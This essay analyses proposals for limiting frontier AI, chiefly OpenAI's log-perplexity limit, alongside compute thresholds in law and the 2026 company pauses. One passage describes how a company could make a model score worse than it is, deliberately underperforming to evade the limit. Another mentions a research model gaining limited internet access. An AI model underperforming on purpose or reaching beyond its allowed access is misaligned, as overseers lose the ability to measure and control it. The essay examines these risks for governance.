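| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
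| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first definition is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common arguments. Chollet's definition gets only "partial" for stability because scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are not comparable. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same ratings.

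The second part of the framework is a list of unscored questions: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. A definition can do well on the first part and badly on the second. For example, a company could write an exact test, run it in private, and change the pass mark when a product came close to it.

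The same questions apply to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which set capability thresholds for adding safeguards or holding back a model. Each company wrote its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic also publishes a record of changes and says it wants independent outside review. The people a wrong decision would affect have no part in either process.

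Most countries have even less influence over such definitions than Microsoft had. Aguilera Briones points out that 19 Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of world output but receive only about 1.12% of global investment in AI, and that they mostly regulate with categories written elsewhere. Aguilera Briones accepts that shared definitions have advantages, such as letting countries compare test results, but recommends that governments build the expertise to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse later revisions. This would cost much less than building their own models.

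Aguilera Briones applies the argument only to decisions that depend on the label "AGI", such as a contractual right that ends once AGI is achieved. Research on whether a model deceives its operators can go ahead without the label. This suggests that a limit could also be based on a measurement instead of the label.

### Log-perplexity as a measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on a level of log-perplexity, to be used with other measurements. They would not go beyond that level until they could better understand and monitor their models.

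Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, or token. A tester takes text that the model has not trained on and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With *N* tokens, the calculation is

*log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)*

Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, or about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

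OpenAI measures this on code from its internal codebase, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki does not state the base of the logarithm. The conversions below assume natural logarithms, which researchers usually use for this kind of error. An older figure fits that assumption. In 2023 OpenAI put GPT-4's error on its own code at slightly more than one bit per word, and 0.91 in natural logarithms is 1.31 bits, though the test data may have changed since then.

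| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.80 | 2.23 | 45% | Below this level, major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
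| 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% | Further major abilities, which Pachocki cannot yet identify |

If OpenAI used base 2 instead, log-perplexities of 0.99, 0.91, 0.80 and 0.70 would correspond to perplexities of 1.99, 1.88, 1.74 and 1.62.

These small differences add up over a passage. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.70 gives the actual wording about four trillion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does. It can do this only by learning more of what makes the text predictable, which in a computer program includes what the program is for and what each line does.

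Pachocki argues that this first stage of training, called pretraining, creates most of a model's abilities, and that later training and prompting bring them out. A measure of pretraining should therefore stay useful after particular benchmarks no longer are. He also worries about what happens when AI starts to improve pretraining itself. After OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

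By Carnap's criteria, log-perplexity is a simple and exact working definition of intelligence, though it has little similarity to common usage. Few people would call a person intelligent for guessing the next token of a company's code. But OpenAI only needs the measure to rise or fall with the abilities that make a model dangerous, early enough for developers to stop.

### Comparing one company's models with another's

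Pachocki admits that companies test on different data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its error per token.

Suppose OpenAI's software splits a 100-word passage into 130 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token. The total error is 130 × 0.80 = 104. Another company's software splits the same passage into 160 tokens, and its model predicts the passage exactly as well. Its total error is also 104, but its log-perplexity is 104 ÷ 160 = 0.65 per token. A rule forbidding models with a log-perplexity below 0.70 would allow the first model and forbid the second.

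The remedy is to divide the total error by the text's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. If the passage is 600 bytes long, both models have an error of 0.25 bits per byte. OpenAI's staff replied to Manheim that such an adjustment was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. He thought a good-faith proposal for a common rule would not have left competitors to explain why it was unfair to them.

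Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models when they cooperate. Its model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two companies divide text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman called this access to OpenAI's data a special case and said that companies would need other shared tests. OpenAI's private code would make a poor permanent standard anyway, because outsiders cannot inspect it and OpenAI could revise it.

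### What a perplexity limit would miss

A larger problem is that log-perplexity does not measure gains from reasoning. A model can solve far more problems by working step by step than by answering at once, but its log-perplexity stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

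A limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5, which more than doubled GPT-4's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a limit might restrict more now than it would have then. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build more capable ones without breaking the limit.

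It is hard to tell how much a given improvement in log-perplexity means because the lowest possible score is unknown. No model could reach zero, since some text, such as a randomly generated password, is unpredictable however intelligent the reader is. On OpenAI's data, moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits on the score could therefore become less cautious as models improved.

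The score also does not show what a model will be able to do. Google DeepMind researchers have noted that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz adds that mathematical ability and log-perplexity may have improved together partly because everything in AI was improving. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

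A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to make their models look worse, whereas Goodhart's law usually concerns people who inflate a score. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

A company could be more subtle. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the company makes the model give each of these a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This adds 0.2 to the average error, so a model at 0.68 would report about 0.88 and appear less advanced than it is. Auditors with access to the model and its training data would probably catch anything so crude. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for a plausible reason and happened to get a worse score.

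Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. The unused methods would accumulate, and someone could steal them, or a company could use them all at once after the limit ended, so they would restrict this research too. They still think even a simple perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could amend the limit and add other restrictions. Pachocki's post does not name such a third party.

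Replying to Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman said he thought it was a mistake to limit the capabilities of the models companies train, and that he would rather limit how much computing power they use. He added that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough, and said companies should stop all training until they agree on rules.

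### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a broader version of the idea in a statement published by OpenAI, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned machine might be beyond our control if it was vastly beyond our understanding. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

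Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it with other evaluations. But they want limits relative to people, and nobody can tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model is smarter than a person. Someone would have to give people and machines the same tests, as Burnell and colleagues propose, and then choose which abilities to limit, since it would be pointless to forbid a program like AlphaGo from being far better than any person at Go.

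The phrase "relative to people" also doesn't specify which people, and neither does "human-level". The statement sets no numerical limit, names no one to judge whether a system has exceeded one, and includes no penalty for doing so. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they didn't propose how society would decide.

Amodei's own proposals, published a few hours earlier, put less weight on how intelligent a model may become and more on what its developer must do. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants federal law to require companies to assess risks before training each new model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for the risk that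 people might lose control of them. Independent evaluators would also work inside each company with the same access as its employees.

Amodei also proposes a speed limit for AI that helps build its own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could do this work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An inspector could check the wait without measuring intelligence, but the law would still have to define which models are new and what counts as helping. For example, a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug in training software is using it, in a small way, to build its successor.

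Part of Amodei's plan depends on a measure of capability. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that "reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities to perplexity but has not named a measure that companies could share. He also suggests that securities law may be preventing Anthropic from publishing its perplexity figures, because the company had just sold shares to the public.

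Altman and Brockman's limits would restrict the aim itself if society really set them, while Amodei's proposal would mainly slow the work and let outsiders inspect it. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei means his list as a minimum for legislation, but thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low and that its rush to build superintelligence encourages others to rush too.

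Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also warned that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules for everyone else. Aguilera Briones raises the same worry about who writes the rules, and it would remain even if the law defined every term exactly.

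### How laws avoid the word

Existing laws often regulate AI models by the number of computing operations used to train them, not by a measure of their intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require developers of such models to take safety measures and report serious incidents, but neither limits how capable a model may be.

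Engineers can estimate the operations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The developer can make this estimate before training begins, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

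This measure is convenient, but the number of operations is only loosely related to what a model can do. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only a quarter as many in two years, and would fall below California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that such thresholds may quickly become out of date. They add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the tools around a model and the computing power used to run it. They also expect regulators to find it difficult to keep changing the threshold.

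Log-perplexity has an advantage here because it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, and considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone. But a company can calculate its computing power before training, whereas it learns the exact log-perplexity only during training. A useful rule might therefore require companies to get permission to train above a certain amount of computing power, and to stop if log-perplexity fell below an agreed level.

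Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, as American law already does in finance and insurance. A regulator would not have to decide whether each new model was intelligent enough to be covered. However, a small company might build something dangerous, especially if training became cheaper, so legislators would still need a way to decide which companies to include.

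Proposals to ban superintelligence need a definition more than these laws do. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. It described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This makes clear what the signatories fear, but inspectors could not confirm that a system met the description until someone had built it, and a ban has to stop the work before then.

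In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody should be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced processors of 2024 without international monitoring. Inspectors could enforce this limit without any theory of intelligence, though it would also restrict a great deal of harmless research. Police similarly enforce drink-driving laws by measuring the alcohol in a driver's blood, without having to define drunkenness. But researchers know from decades of accidents and experiments how alcohol affects driving, while nobody has comparable evidence about how many processors, or what log-perplexity, would make a model uncontrollable.

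The United States government recently made the word "superintelligence" more confusing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If agencies only swap the terms, a spam filter could officially count as superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover nearly everything that people now call AI.

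The voluntary accord that accompanied the order does not depend on how anyone defines the term. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four requirements: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and report to a committee of the board. The signatories included the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, and Brockman for OpenAI. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could use those meetings to discuss a common measure. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and each company can choose its own auditor.

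### What the pauses achieved

Two companies slowed down in 2026 without settling what intelligence is. One of them, OpenAI, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its November account of how it manages risk. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that they had made such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

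Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also adopted a shorter version of the waiting period he wants in law. It must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, except for safety work.

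The six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In their reaction to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median of 2 to 3 days. One reason is that other companies keep working during the delay. Suppose one company would develop a dangerous capability in 200 days and a competitor would do so in 203. If only the first company waits 42 days, the capability arrives 3 days later, but if both have to wait, it arrives 42 days later. This is the best argument for a legal waiting period, although an American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

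Research inside Anthropic also continues during the delay. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale work will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Larsen and colleagues expect unused progress to accumulate in the same way under a perplexity limit. That progress could let Anthropic train a better model in January than it would have in November.

The delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses the time well. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. These changes could make a model harder to steal or misuse even if it arrives only a few days later. The number of days gained therefore measures control over pace,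 but it is a poor measure of whether the pause made anyone safer.

Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and what would allow them to start again. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic stated in its share sale documents that Amodei's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company can therefore end its delay whenever it judges the safety work sufficient, and outsiders have no agreed test for disputing that judgement. Such a test would need to define adequate security and monitoring. Pachocki's suggested milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning, is a start, but he does not specify how reliable the successor would have to be.
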